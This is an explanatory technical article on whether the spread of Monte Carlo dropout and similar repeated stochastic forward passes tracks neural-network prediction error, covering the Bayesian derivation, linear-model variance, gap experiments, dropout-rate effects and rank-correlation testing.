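# Does the Spread of Repeated Stochastic Forward Passes Track Prediction Error? Testing It with Rank Correlation

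## Repeated stochastic passes and the question asked of their spread

Repeated stochastic forward passes are a method for estimating how uncertain a neural network's prediction is. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. It is stochastic if some part of the computation is random, so that the same input gives a somewhat different output each time. Users run the network many times on one input and measure the spread of the outputs. They treat a wide spread as a warning that the prediction may be wrong and a narrow spread as reassurance. One way to test this interpretation is to compute the rank correlation between the spread and the actual errors on a test set with known answers.

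Machine learning mostly aims to make accurate predictions, while statistics mostly aims to estimate their error. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes the field between them as an attempt to do both at once, so that a model given a request beyond its abilities returns something like "I don't know". Most models in practical use cannot do this, and the method fills that gap.

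### From one fixed answer to many

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on the training examples are close to the known answers. After that the weights stay fixed, and the same input gives the same output every time. That single number doesn't indicate how far off it might be.

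Dropout began as a training technique, not a way to estimate uncertainty. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) to reduce overfitting, in which a large network fits the peculiarities of a small training set and then does badly on new data. Each time a training example comes up, dropout omits each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) with probability 0.5, so no unit can depend on particular others being present. On 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, dropout combined with a limit on the size of the weights reduced errors to about 130, compared with 160 for the best published standard network.

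Dropout omits units at random during training, which amounts to training a huge family of smaller networks that share their weights. A single layer of ten units already yields 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) call these "thinned" networks in *Dropout*. The convention at prediction time is to switch dropout off and use all the units. Twice as many units are then active as in training, so Hinton and colleagues halved the outgoing weights to compensate. They found that this full network performs much like an average over many thinned ones. PyTorch's documentation page *Dropout* describes a variant in which the software multiplies the surviving values by 1/(1 − p) during training, where p is the dropout probability. The dropout layer then does nothing at prediction time, so anyone who wants random outputs has to switch it back on.

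Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through a network several times with dropout left on, omitting a new random set of units on each pass. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed it in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, with a derivation that treats dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference. Much of its popularity probably comes from convenience. It works without changes on any network already trained with dropout, and the passes can run in parallel.

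### The procedure on one input

In an invented example, a network estimates a child's age in months from an X-ray of the hand. With dropout on, five passes over one X-ray give 121, 124, 122, 125 and 123. The prediction is their mean, 123 months. The outputs are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0 months from the mean, and the average of the squares of these distances is 2. This average is the variance, which measures the spread of the outputs. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.4 months. The child's true age, calculated from the date of birth, is 129 months, so the error is 6 months.

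In general, for T passes with outputs y₁ to y_T and a true value y:

- prediction: ȳ = (y₁ + … + y_T) / T
- spread: s² = [(y₁ − ȳ)² + … + (y_T − ȳ)²] / T
- error: e = |ȳ − y|

People want to use the spread in place of the error because it can be computed for every new X-ray, even when the child's true age, which is needed to compute the error, is unknown.

Some variations in the arithmetic don't change which inputs have the larger spread. Many programs divide by T − 1 instead of T, which turns the 2 into 2.5 but multiplies the spread of every input by the same factor. Gal and Ghahramani add a constant to the variance to represent noise in the data. Reporting the standard deviation instead of the variance also keeps the inputs in the same order.

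The number of passes matters more, because a spread estimated from very few passes is partly noise, and that noise changes how the inputs rank by spread. If the outputs are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 70% of the true variance with 5 passes, 47% with 10, and 14% with 100.

In the example, all five outputs are too low, by between 4 and 8 months. A shared error, one that all passes make alike, does not affect their spread. However, one X-ray is not enough to judge the method. The spread may still be informative across a thousand X-rays, even though a single prediction can be far off despite a small spread, or close to the truth by luck despite a large one.

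For classification the procedure is nearly the same, except that the passes give probabilities and the answer is either right or wrong. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) applied it to a network that sorted photographs of the retina into healthy and diseased. The disease was diabetic retinopathy, a common cause of blindness. For one image, the probability of disease averaged 0.36 over the passes, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The mean was below the threshold of 0.5, so the image was classified as healthy, which was correct. For another, the mean was 0.68 and the standard deviation 0.27, and the classification as diseased was wrong.

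### Other sources of randomness

Dropout is only one way to make the passes differ.

- **Sampled weights.** Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, gave each weight a learned probability distribution in place of a fixed value, so that every pass can use a fresh draw of all the weights.
- **Random changes to the input.** Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, flipped, rotated and rescaled a medical scan and added noise to it before each pass, then undid the movement in the output so that the results were comparable.
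- **Batch statistics.** Many networks rescale each unit's input by the mean and variance of the group of examples in process at the time, and Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, accompanied the input with a different random group of training examples on each pass.
- **Random choice of words.** A language model draws each next word from a probability distribution, so the same question can receive different answers although the weights and the input are identical.

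A deep ensemble gives a similar set of outputs without random forward passes. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks separately, five by default, each with a different random initialization and data order. Each trained network is deterministic, and the disagreement among them serves as the uncertainty estimate. A deep ensemble requires several training runs instead of one, which is the main reason Monte Carlo dropout is still used as an alternative.

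### What kind of uncertainty the spread is meant to capture

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the terms to the Greek *episteme* (knowledge) and the Latin *alea* (the rolling of dice). *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) did much to popularize the distinction in deep learning, using tasks such as estimating distance from a photograph. Sensor noise is aleatoric because taking more photographs with the same camera does not remove it. Uncertainty about a kind of scene that was rare in the training data is epistemic because more examples would reduce it.

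The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability, combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) uses it to split the total variance of a future observation at a given input into two parts. The aleatoric part is the noise variance, averaged over all the weight settings that remain plausible after training. The epistemic part is the variance of the mean prediction across those settings, which the spread of dropout passes is supposed to estimate. To include the noise, Kendall and Gal gave the network a second output that predicts a noise variance for each input, and added its average over the passes to the spread. Unlike a constant, this term varies from input to input, so it can change the ranking.

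The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. A coin toss is the textbook example of randomness, but someone with a complete physical description of the coin and the throw could predict the result better than chance. So the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the distinction contradictory as used in machine learning. More data also does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, although it is commonly defined as the part that more data removes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this by constructing a noise-free uncertainty that no amount of further data of the same kind reduces, but that a single observation of a different kind eliminates.

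The rough distinction between ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) and noise is good enough for testing a spread against errors. Both contribute to the measured error, so a spread that captured the epistemic part perfectly would still miss the share that comes from noisy data.

### Ordering, calibration and decisions

People who ask whether the spread "works" may be asking any of three questions, and the answer to one can be good while the answer to another is bad.

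**Ordering** concerns whether a larger spread goes with a larger error, for example whether X-rays with a standard deviation of 3 months tend to have larger errors than those with 1.4. This relationship can fail badly. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained small networks on artificial data with a gap in the middle, where the networks had no examples. Errors in the gap were high, but the dropout spread was about the same there as everywhere else. These were toy problems, and the researchers call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method outright.

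An uncertainty is **calibrated** if it matches the typical size of the errors made at that level of uncertainty. For example, if the spread is calibrated, predictions for X-rays with a standard deviation of about 1.4 months also have a root mean squared error of about 1.4 months. If that error is 6 months, the spread is too small by a factor of about four. In classification, the corresponding test is whether about 80% of the answers given with 80% probability are right. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is separate from accuracy, since a network can be accurate and miscalibrated, or the reverse.

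A method can also do well on either ordering or calibration and fail on the other. Multiplying every standard deviation in the test set by ten leaves the order unchanged but makes calibrated values ten times too large. A method that assigns the same standard deviation to every X-ray is calibrated if that value equals the typical error over the whole set, but it gives no order. Dropout gives a particular reason to check calibration, because the size of the standard deviations depends on the chosen dropout rate. Seoh (2019), in *Qualitative Analysis of Monte Carlo Dropout*, fitted one small network to 20 data points at several dropout rates. The uncertainty band widened as the rate rose, then narrowed at 0.9, where the prediction had flattened into an almost horizontal line.

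**Usefulness for a decision** is a separate question. A common plan is to let the network handle the cases with a small spread and send the rest to a person. Leibig and colleagues tried this on 53,576 retinal images. When they sent the 20% with the largest spread to a doctor, the network's accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% when they picked the 20% at random. The spread therefore ordered the images better than chance, but whether it did so well enough is harder to say. Doctors would have to read more than 10,000 images to raise accuracy on the others by some three percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a doctor's hour costs and how much harm a missed case does, and measures of the ordering include neither.

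### Why ranks

Many evaluations of uncertainty do not test the ordering by itself. Teye and colleagues name the predictive log likelihood as the main measure for regression. This is the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the true value, so it depends on both the accuracy of the prediction and the size of the uncertainty. Spearman's coefficient is a common choice for testing the ordering alone. It ranks the spreads and the errors separately, then measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

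Ranks suit this question better than the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. There is no reason to expect a straight line here, because the spread is in squared months and the error is in months. Pearson's coefficient also changes when the variance is replaced by the standard deviation, whereas the ranks do not. Ranks also limit the influence of extreme cases, which matters because spreads and errors both tend to have many small values and a few very large ones. *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* (2025), on brain tumour scans, reports Pearson coefficients of 0.30 to 0.38 but Spearman coefficients of only 0.11 to 0.12 on the same images. A few scans with both a very large spread and a very large error could produce such a gap.

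*FFR* (2026) includes a recent test of this kind, comparing a new training method for regression with Monte Carlo dropout using 10 passes. Averaged over four artificial tasks, the correlation between dropout spread and absolute error was 0.333, and dropout took about 5.5 times as much compute as a single pass. The correlation can also change with the inputs. On data from a simulated four-legged robot, *Perturb and Correct* (2026) reports a correlation for dropout of 0.38 when the test inputs resembled the training data and −0.02 when they were moderately far from it.

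## What dropout variance measures

Whether the spread can rank errors depends on what makes it large or small. Gal and Ghahramani derived the dropout variance as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. However, for a simple model the variance can be written out exactly, and it depends on how strongly the output relies on individual units. The training data affect it only through the learned weights.

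### Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference uses a probability distribution over the weights instead of one best setting. The distribution before seeing any data is the prior. Updating the prior on the data gives the posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the prediction over the posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, and Gal and Ghahramani work around this in five steps.

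1. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a family of simpler distributions. "Closest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.
2. Dropout supplies the family. Each member, q, consists of a set of adjustable weights and a random mask that sets some of them to zero.
3. Finding the closest q is equivalent to minimizing a sum of two terms. One is the average of −log p(Y | X, ω) over draws of the weights ω from q, which is small when the weights fit the training answers Y for the training inputs X. The other is the KL divergence between q and the prior.
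4. With one random mask per training example, the first term becomes the ordinary training error under dropout. The second becomes, approximately, a penalty on the squared weights, which many people add anyway under the name of weight decay. Ordinary dropout training therefore already minimizes this sum.
5. Each stochastic forward pass uses a new mask, so it is one draw of the weights from q. The mean and variance over the passes then estimate the mean and variance of the prediction.

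With s² for the variance over the passes, the result is:

predictive variance ≈ 1/τ + s²

The term 1/τ is the variance of the noise in the data. The derivation gives τ = (1 − p)l²/(2Nλ), where p is the dropout rate, N the number of training examples, λ the strength of the weight decay, and l a prior assumption about how quickly the function varies. This expression does not depend on the test input, so the noise term is constant and does not change the ranking. A rank correlation therefore tests only s².

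The Bayesian model behind the derivation is a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one Gaussian process into the next. An ordinary Gaussian process allows exact calculation on small problems, so it often serves as the standard of comparison.

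Gal and Ghahramani's demonstration used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, Hawaii. Far beyond the end of the data, a network with dropout switched off predicted an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout left on, the mean was still wrong, but the spread was wide. The spread kept growing with distance from the data for ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, but stayed bounded for tanh units, whose output levels off.

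### The exact variance of a linear model

A linear model has no hidden units and predicts f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Suppose dropout removes each term with probability p and multiplies the surviving terms by 1/(1 − p), as PyTorch does. Each term then carries a random factor that equals 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. The mean of this factor is 1 and its variance is p/(1 − p). Because the terms drop out independently, their variances add up:

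variance of f(x) = p/(1 − p) × (w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + …)

Take p = 0.2, weights (2, −1) and input (1, 3). The terms are 2 and −3, so the prediction without dropout is −1. The squares add up to 4 + 9 = 13, and p/(1 − p) is 0.25, which gives a variance of 3.25. With only two terms there are four possible passes, so it is easy to check:

| Terms kept | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.64 | −1.25 |
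| first only | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| second only | 0.16 | −3.75 |
| neither | 0.04 | 0 |

The mean of these outputs is −1 and their variance is 3.25.

Doubling the input to (2, 6) doubles the prediction to −2 and quadruples the variance to 13, whether or not the training set contained many inputs near (2, 6). The formula doesn't include the training inputs, which affect the result only by determining the weights. Two training sets that lead to the same weights therefore give the same spread at every input, even if one has 50 examples and the other 50,000.

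*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses linear regression as a sanity check for methods of this kind. Under exact Bayesian inference for the same model, with noise variance σ² and prior variance v for each weight, the variance of the prediction at x is xᵀ(XᵀX/σ² + I/v)⁻¹x, where the rows of X are the training inputs. This variance also quadruples when x doubles, so the quadrupling alone is not a flaw in dropout. But the dropout formula has no term corresponding to XᵀX, which grows with every example and lowers the variance most in the directions where examples are plentiful.

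Training does affect the variance indirectly. Under dropout, the expected squared error on a training example equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance over the masks, so training pushes the variance down at the training inputs. *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* (2022) proves that an optimally trained network with an infinitely wide dropout layer has zero variance on its training set. The spread can therefore be smaller near the training data than elsewhere, but only through the learned weights.

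### What the variance responds to in practice

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the variance after training for a still simpler network, which has no input and adds 500 weights together. They trained it on 3,200 numbers with an average of 10. If the weights are equal, each contributes about 0.02, their squares add up to 0.2, and the formula gives a variance of 0.05 at a dropout rate of 0.2. At a rate of 0.5, the variance is 0.2.

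The measured variances were close to this. At the lower rate they were 0.058 when the training numbers had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when it was 10. At the higher rate they were 0.214 and 0.249. The real uncertainty about the average differs much more. By the usual formula σ²/n, its variance is about 0.0003 for the first training set and 0.03 for the second, a factor of 100. The dropout variance changed little by comparison, and its formula does not include the number of training examples.

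Verdoja and Kyrki then trained small non-linear networks. On a noisy constant function, a network whose last layer had a bias (an added constant that dropout leaves alone) set all its weights to zero and stored the answer in the bias. The spread vanished, although the data were still noisy. Without that bias, the spread grew with the size of the value to be predicted. On the X-rays of children's hands, such a network would tend to give older children larger spreads simply because their ages in months are larger numbers. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, because non-linear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken the link between spread and output size.

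### The dispute over the Bayesian reading

Several critics have questioned whether dropout variance should be called Bayesian uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating every training example leaves the distribution of the passes unchanged, because training minimizes an average error and the duplicates don't change that average. A Bayesian posterior would narrow. In linear regression with a weak prior, for example, doubling the data halves the variance. They admit that their example is "somewhat contrived", but it isolates the cause, a dropout rate that does not depend on the data.

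The Bayesian defence is that the dropout rate should depend on the data. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) treats the rate as another parameter of the approximate posterior q, to be fitted during training. Gal and colleagues concede that with a fixed rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which soon damages the fit. In their objective, the KL term pulls the rate towards 0.5, but its influence is divided by the number of examples, so the rate falls as data accumulate. When they tested this on a straight line with added noise, the fitted rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 training points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty also shrank. Osband and colleagues accept this as an improvement but object that it does not guarantee how close the result is to exact inference.

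The duplication argument also assumes fixed weight decay. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that for a fixed prior the derivation requires weaker decay as the dataset grows. Weakening the decay satisfies the derivation but does not correct the spread. It lets the weights grow, and in the linear formula larger weights increase the variance, which should shrink with more data.

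*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) offers another defence by treating the dropout noise as part of the prior rather than as an approximation to the posterior. A fixed rate is then natural, and the objection that the noise doesn't shrink with more data no longer applies. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, reach a similar interpretation but see it as a weakness of the method. If the masks come from the prior and are not updated with the data, the spread over the masks reflects an assumption made before training.

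Le Folgoc and colleagues also object to the shape of the distribution. A network with P weights, each of which dropout can remove, has at most 2^P versions, and q gives all its probability to these. In their test with 10 weights, none of the 1,024 versions was the true function, so q gave it probability zero. The distribution also has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has only one. These points are correct, but they matter less for a ranking than they may seem to, because a distribution on a few separate points can still have the right variance. For example, a fair choice between −1 and 1 has the same variance as a standard normal distribution. The positions of the peaks are a more serious problem, because they come from the design of dropout and have nothing to do with what the data leave uncertain.

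Step 4 of the derivation has a related flaw, because the KL divergence between a distribution on separate points and a smooth one is not finite. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani therefore blur each point very slightly and treat the resulting large term as a constant. In *Variational Bayesian dropout*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) call the original objective ill-defined for this reason and replace it with a related quantity, the limit that such repairs approach. Ghahramani co-wrote both papers, which suggests that the objection is sound and that he thought the approach worth repairing.

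Much of this dispute does not affect a rank correlation. In the linear model, the factor p/(1 − p) is the same for every input, so fitting the dropout rate to the amount of data scales all the spreads equally. This may improve calibration, but it does not change their order. The rank correlation depends on whether the spread is larger for inputs with larger errors.

### Two clusters and the gap between them

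A natural test is to train a network on two separate clusters of data and look at the spread of its predictions in the gap between them. Foong and colleagues prove that the spread cannot rise there for fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, when dropout removes hidden units but not inputs.

The proof extends the linear formula. The first layer is not random, so each hidden unit i has a fixed output hᵢ(x) for a given input x. The final output is a linear model of these values, and its variance is p/(1 − p) times the sum of wᵢ²hᵢ(x)². A ReLU output is zero on one side of a boundary and grows linearly on the other, so its square is zero and then a rising parabola. This curve is convex, meaning that between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them, and a sum of convex curves is also convex. So if the variance is 0.1 at both clusters, it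 is at most 0.1 everywhere on the line between them, whatever the training procedure or prior.

Most networks in use have more than one hidden layer. Foong and colleagues also prove that with two hidden layers, some choice of weights can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance, at any dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1. This proof also assumes that dropout is not applied to the inputs. Deeper networks could therefore show a raised spread in the gap if training finds such weights.

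In experiments, the dropout spread did not rise between clusters of data as it should have. Compared with a Gaussian process that corresponds to exact inference in an infinitely wide network, the dropout standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them. Adding layers did not help. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from the posterior, did show the rise in networks with one and two hidden layers, so the failure comes from the approximation rather than the Bayesian model.

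They also tried a practical use of the spread on ship propulsion data. Each method started with five examples and added the one with the largest variance, 50 times. For the Gaussian process matched to one hidden layer, this reduced the test error to 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choices. For dropout with one hidden layer, it raised the error from 0.22 to 0.69. With three hidden layers, dropout did slightly better than random, at 0.38 compared with 0.43.

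*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) provides some contrary evidence, though not about dropout itself. It examines networks that give every weight its own independent normal distribution, for which Foong and colleagues prove a similar limit. With three hidden layers, these networks showed a clear rise between clusters, though a smaller one than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo showed.

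Djupskås and colleagues tested dropout itself and found that its spread stayed nearly flat across a gap in the data. Their one-dimensional data came from a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve, with inputs from −1.3 to 1.3 and none between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained on 15, 50 and 150 points with a dropout rate of 0.15 and compared the result with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior. Both showed narrow uncertainty bands near the data and wide ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout band had nearly the same width throughout at all three training-set sizes. More noise in the data widened it by about the same amount everywhere. The network had two hidden layers, so this result does not follow from the convexity theorem.

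Four training runs from different random starts gave different mean curves but the same flat spread. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled the passes from several such runs, the spread widened in the gap in the training data, because the runs' predictions differed most there. This is only a partial fix, and it requires several training runs, as a deep ensemble does.

In a two-dimensional experiment, the training data had a circular hole, and the target function oscillated rapidly inside it. The dropout network was trained on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500, so that both fitted the sampled region about equally well. The Gaussian process's variance was larger in the hole. The dropout network's variance was constant everywhere, even though its errors in the hole were large, because the forward passes shared those errors. Ranking inputs by a constant spread would reflect only small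 fluctuations.

The formula for one hidden layer suggests how this can be consistent with the Mauna Loa result, where the spread did widen away from the data. Far outside the data, ReLU outputs keep growing, and the variance grows with them. In a gap near the middle of the data, the hidden units have outputs of ordinary size, so the variance is ordinary too. If this is right, the spread responds to large hidden-unit outputs, which sometimes coincide with unfamiliar inputs.

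### The effect of the dropout rate

Researchers have to choose the dropout rate, and their choices vary widely. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) used 0.1% in a small network for turbulent flow, where dropout was the least accurate of the four types of method compared. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.5% and 5% on small regression tasks and 50% for handwritten digits. With the same weights, raising the rate from 0.1% to 50% would multiply the variance in the linear formula by about 1,000.

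In a trained network, the effect of the dropout rate on variance depends on whether the weights can adapt. Gal and Ghahramani trained tanh networks at rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The spreads differed early in training but were almost indistinguishable by the end. Verdoja and Kyrki also retrained for each rate, yet the variance roughly quadrupled between 0.2 and 0.5. So retraining may cancel the effect of the rate or leave it almost unchanged.

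Changing the dropout rate only at prediction time keeps the weights fixed. Luna, Luna and Figueiredo did this in *Characterizing Monte Carlo Dropout to Quantify Uncertainty in Trained Neural Networks*, using a network with five hidden layers that predicts California house values. They trained it at a rate of 0.5 and ran 100 passes at each of several rates. The table gives the standard deviations, in thousands of dollars, for four test cases with true values of about $40,000 (A), $178,000 (B and C) and $500,000 (D).

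| Rate at prediction | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.6 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 28.9 |
| 0.2 | 34.6 | 14.4 | 13.2 | 40.3 |
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 32.1 | 65.2 |
| 0.7 | 67.4 | 61.7 | 57.2 | 128 |
| 0.8 | 73.7 | 120 | 101 | 156 |

In a linear model, all four spreads would grow by the same factor. Here, as the dropout rate rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the spread of A triples while that of B grows more than twelvefold, and A drops from second place to last. This change is too large to be noise from using only 100 passes. At 0.1 and 0.2 the four spreads are in the same order as the four errors, but at 0.8 A has the smallest spread despite having the second-largest error. These cases show that in a deep network the dropout rate can change the ranking of the spreads as well as their scale, though four cases are too few to show which rate orders the whole test set best.

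The dropout rate also affects calibration and accuracy differently. At a rate of 0.1, none of the four 95% intervals contained the true value, and at 0.7 all four did. Average test error, however, was lowest at rates between 0.4 and 0.6, around the rate used in training.

People often choose the dropout rate for accuracy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and uses 12.5%. This choice also sets the size of the spread, though it is not made for that purpose. Gal, Hron and Kendall mention choosing the rate by log likelihood on held-out data instead, which at least takes the size of the spread into account. A report of a rank correlation for dropout should therefore state the rate used in training and at prediction, since the same network can give a different coefficient at another rate.

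## Why spread can track error, and which errors it misses

Computing the spread doesn't use the true value, so spread can track error only if the outputs are related to the truth in a suitable way. A short derivation shows what that relation must be.

### The error of the mean and the errors of single passes

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an identity for groups of separately trained networks that share the work by averaging their outputs. The algebra is the same for repeated passes through one network. For one input with outputs y₁ to y_T, mean ȳ and true value y, the distance of a single output from the truth splits into two parts:

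yᵢ − y = (yᵢ − ȳ) + (ȳ − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (yᵢ − ȳ)² + (ȳ − y)² + 2(yᵢ − ȳ)(ȳ − y). Averaged over all passes, the last term vanishes, because the distances from the mean add up to zero. The first term becomes the spread, s². Rearranged, the result is:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of single passes − spread

Suppose three passes give 9, 10 and 11, and the true value is either 10 or 20.

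| | Truth 10 | Truth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared errors of the passes | 1, 0, 1 | 121, 100, 81 |
| Their average | 0.67 | 100.67 |
| Spread | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Squared error of the mean | 0 | 100 |

The spread is 0.67 in both cases, while the squared error is 0 in one and 100 in the other.

The identity subtracts the spread from the average single-pass error, so if two groups of networks have equally accurate members, the group that disagrees more has the more accurate mean. This suited Krogh and Vedelsby, who wanted accurate averages, but using the spread as a warning requires a larger spread to go with a larger error. That happens only where the average single-pass error increases by more than the spread does. If one X-ray has a spread of 2 and another a spread of 5, the second has the larger error only if its average single-pass squared error is higher by more than 3.

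Because the mean's squared error cannot be negative, the identity guarantees that the average squared error of single passes is at least as large as the spread. When the passes disagree widely, they can't all be close to the truth, but their mean can be, as when two passes give 0 and 20 and the truth is 10. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that low disagreement does not imply low error. Predictors that share a strong bias will agree even on inputs far from the training data.

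In their own experiment, five small networks learned a square wave from 200 random examples, and their disagreement and error rose and fell together fairly closely. When the networks picked their own training examples, each time taking the one they disagreed on most out of 800 candidates, they reached a lower error than with random examples. These networks were trained separately, though, and the same strategy backfired for dropout with one hidden layer on the ship propulsion data.

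### When the truth looks like one more pass

Spread must match error on average if the forecasts and the truth are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when any of them are swapped. Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, call a forecast reliable when the truth behaves like one more member of the set of forecasts. For the X-rays, someone given the five outputs and the true age in random order would then be able to identify the true age only by chance.

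Exchangeable values can depend on each other. Across a set of X-rays, passes on the same X-ray are strongly dependent, since one output of 121 months makes another near 121 likely. Exchangeability only requires the true age to have the same relation to each pass as the passes have to each other.

The match between spread and error follows from the identity in three steps.

1. Let D be the expected squared difference between two passes. If the truth is exchangeable with the passes, the expected squared difference between a pass and the truth is also D.
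2. The average squared difference between two passes is always twice the sample variance, the version of the variance that divides by T − 1. For 9, 10 and 11, the squared differences are 1, 1 and 4, with an average of 2, and the sample variance is 1. So the expected sample variance is D/2, and the expected value of s², which divides by T, is (T − 1)/T × D/2.
3. By the identity, the expected squared error of the mean is D − (T − 1)/T × D/2, which equals (T + 1)/T × D/2.

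Therefore:

expected squared error of the mean = (T + 1)/T × expected sample variance

The single-pass error, D, is twice the expected sample variance, so it grows faster than the spread. The factor (T + 1)/T appears because the mean of a few passes is slightly random. The factor is 1.2 for five passes and 1.01 for a hundred.

For the X-ray with outputs between 121 and 125 months, the sample variance is 2.5, so the predicted squared error is 3, or an error of about 1.7 months, but the actual error was 6 months. One case can't refute a statement about averages, and even under exchangeability, the true age would lie above all five outputs for one X-ray in six. If errors this large were typical, though, the condition would fail.

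If the condition holds at every input, inputs with a larger expected spread also have a larger expected squared error, so ranking by spread is justified. Dropout training does not enforce the condition, because it pushes down the spread and the squared error of the mean together, without comparing them.

### Noise, shared error and variance between passes

Suppose the true value is f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². Let m be the mean of infinitely many passes at input x, and v their variance. The expected squared error of the mean of T passes is then:

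σ² + (m − f(x))² + v/T

The first term is noise in the data, and the second is the square of the shared error. Only the third comes from the variance between passes, v, and averaging makes it small. With a noise variance of 9, a shared error of 5 months, v = 2 and 100 passes, the sum is 9 + 25 + 0.02, so the spread contributes almost nothing to the error it is supposed to predict. It can only serve as a proxy for the other two terms, which works if they are large for the same inputs as v. That is plausible for some kinds of input, such as unusual X-rays on which the network's predictions are wrong and also vary between passes, but it has to be tested.

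Dropout directly measures only v. Estimating noise requires a separate output, like the one Kendall and Gal added. Error shared across passes explains why dropout variance can stay flat in data gaps even though errors there are large. It also occurs when a cough detector makes the same confident mistake on every pass or a language model repeats one wrong answer.

How much of the error is shared depends on what the method varies. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use a similar split into noise, bias and variance, but average over training sets and training runs. Their variance therefore comes from both the choice of training examples and the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. Dropout passes all come from one training set and one run. If the starting weights shift the network's predictions, they shift every pass, and the resulting error counts as shared.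 In a deep ensemble, each member has its own starting weights, so this error shows up in the spread. If all members learn from the same examples, however, they still share any error caused by those examples being unrepresentative.

Some errors remain even after averaging over many training sets and runs. Jiménez and colleagues attribute most of them to regularization, the measures that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. They trained a deep ensemble on an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. The ensemble smoothed out the oscillations. Its members agreed there, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low where the curve was hardest to learn.

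The networks in this ensemble also estimated the noise variance, and on the left their estimates were far too high. Networks learn this estimate from the squared distance between prediction and data, which includes both noise and systematic error. Jiménez and colleagues treat this as a failure because it counts the model's lack of knowledge as noise. But it may help rank errors, since the sum of spread and estimated noise can be large where the network is wrong, even if the spread alone is not. This presumably works only for inputs that resemble the training data, where the network could learn the size of its errors.

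Yes-or-no classification needs a different condition, because the passes give probabilities while the truth is 0 or 1. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same distribution of outputs, the share of "yes" cases equals the mean of that distribution. The mean then has zero error relative to this share, so by Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the average squared error of single passes relative to the same share equals the spread.

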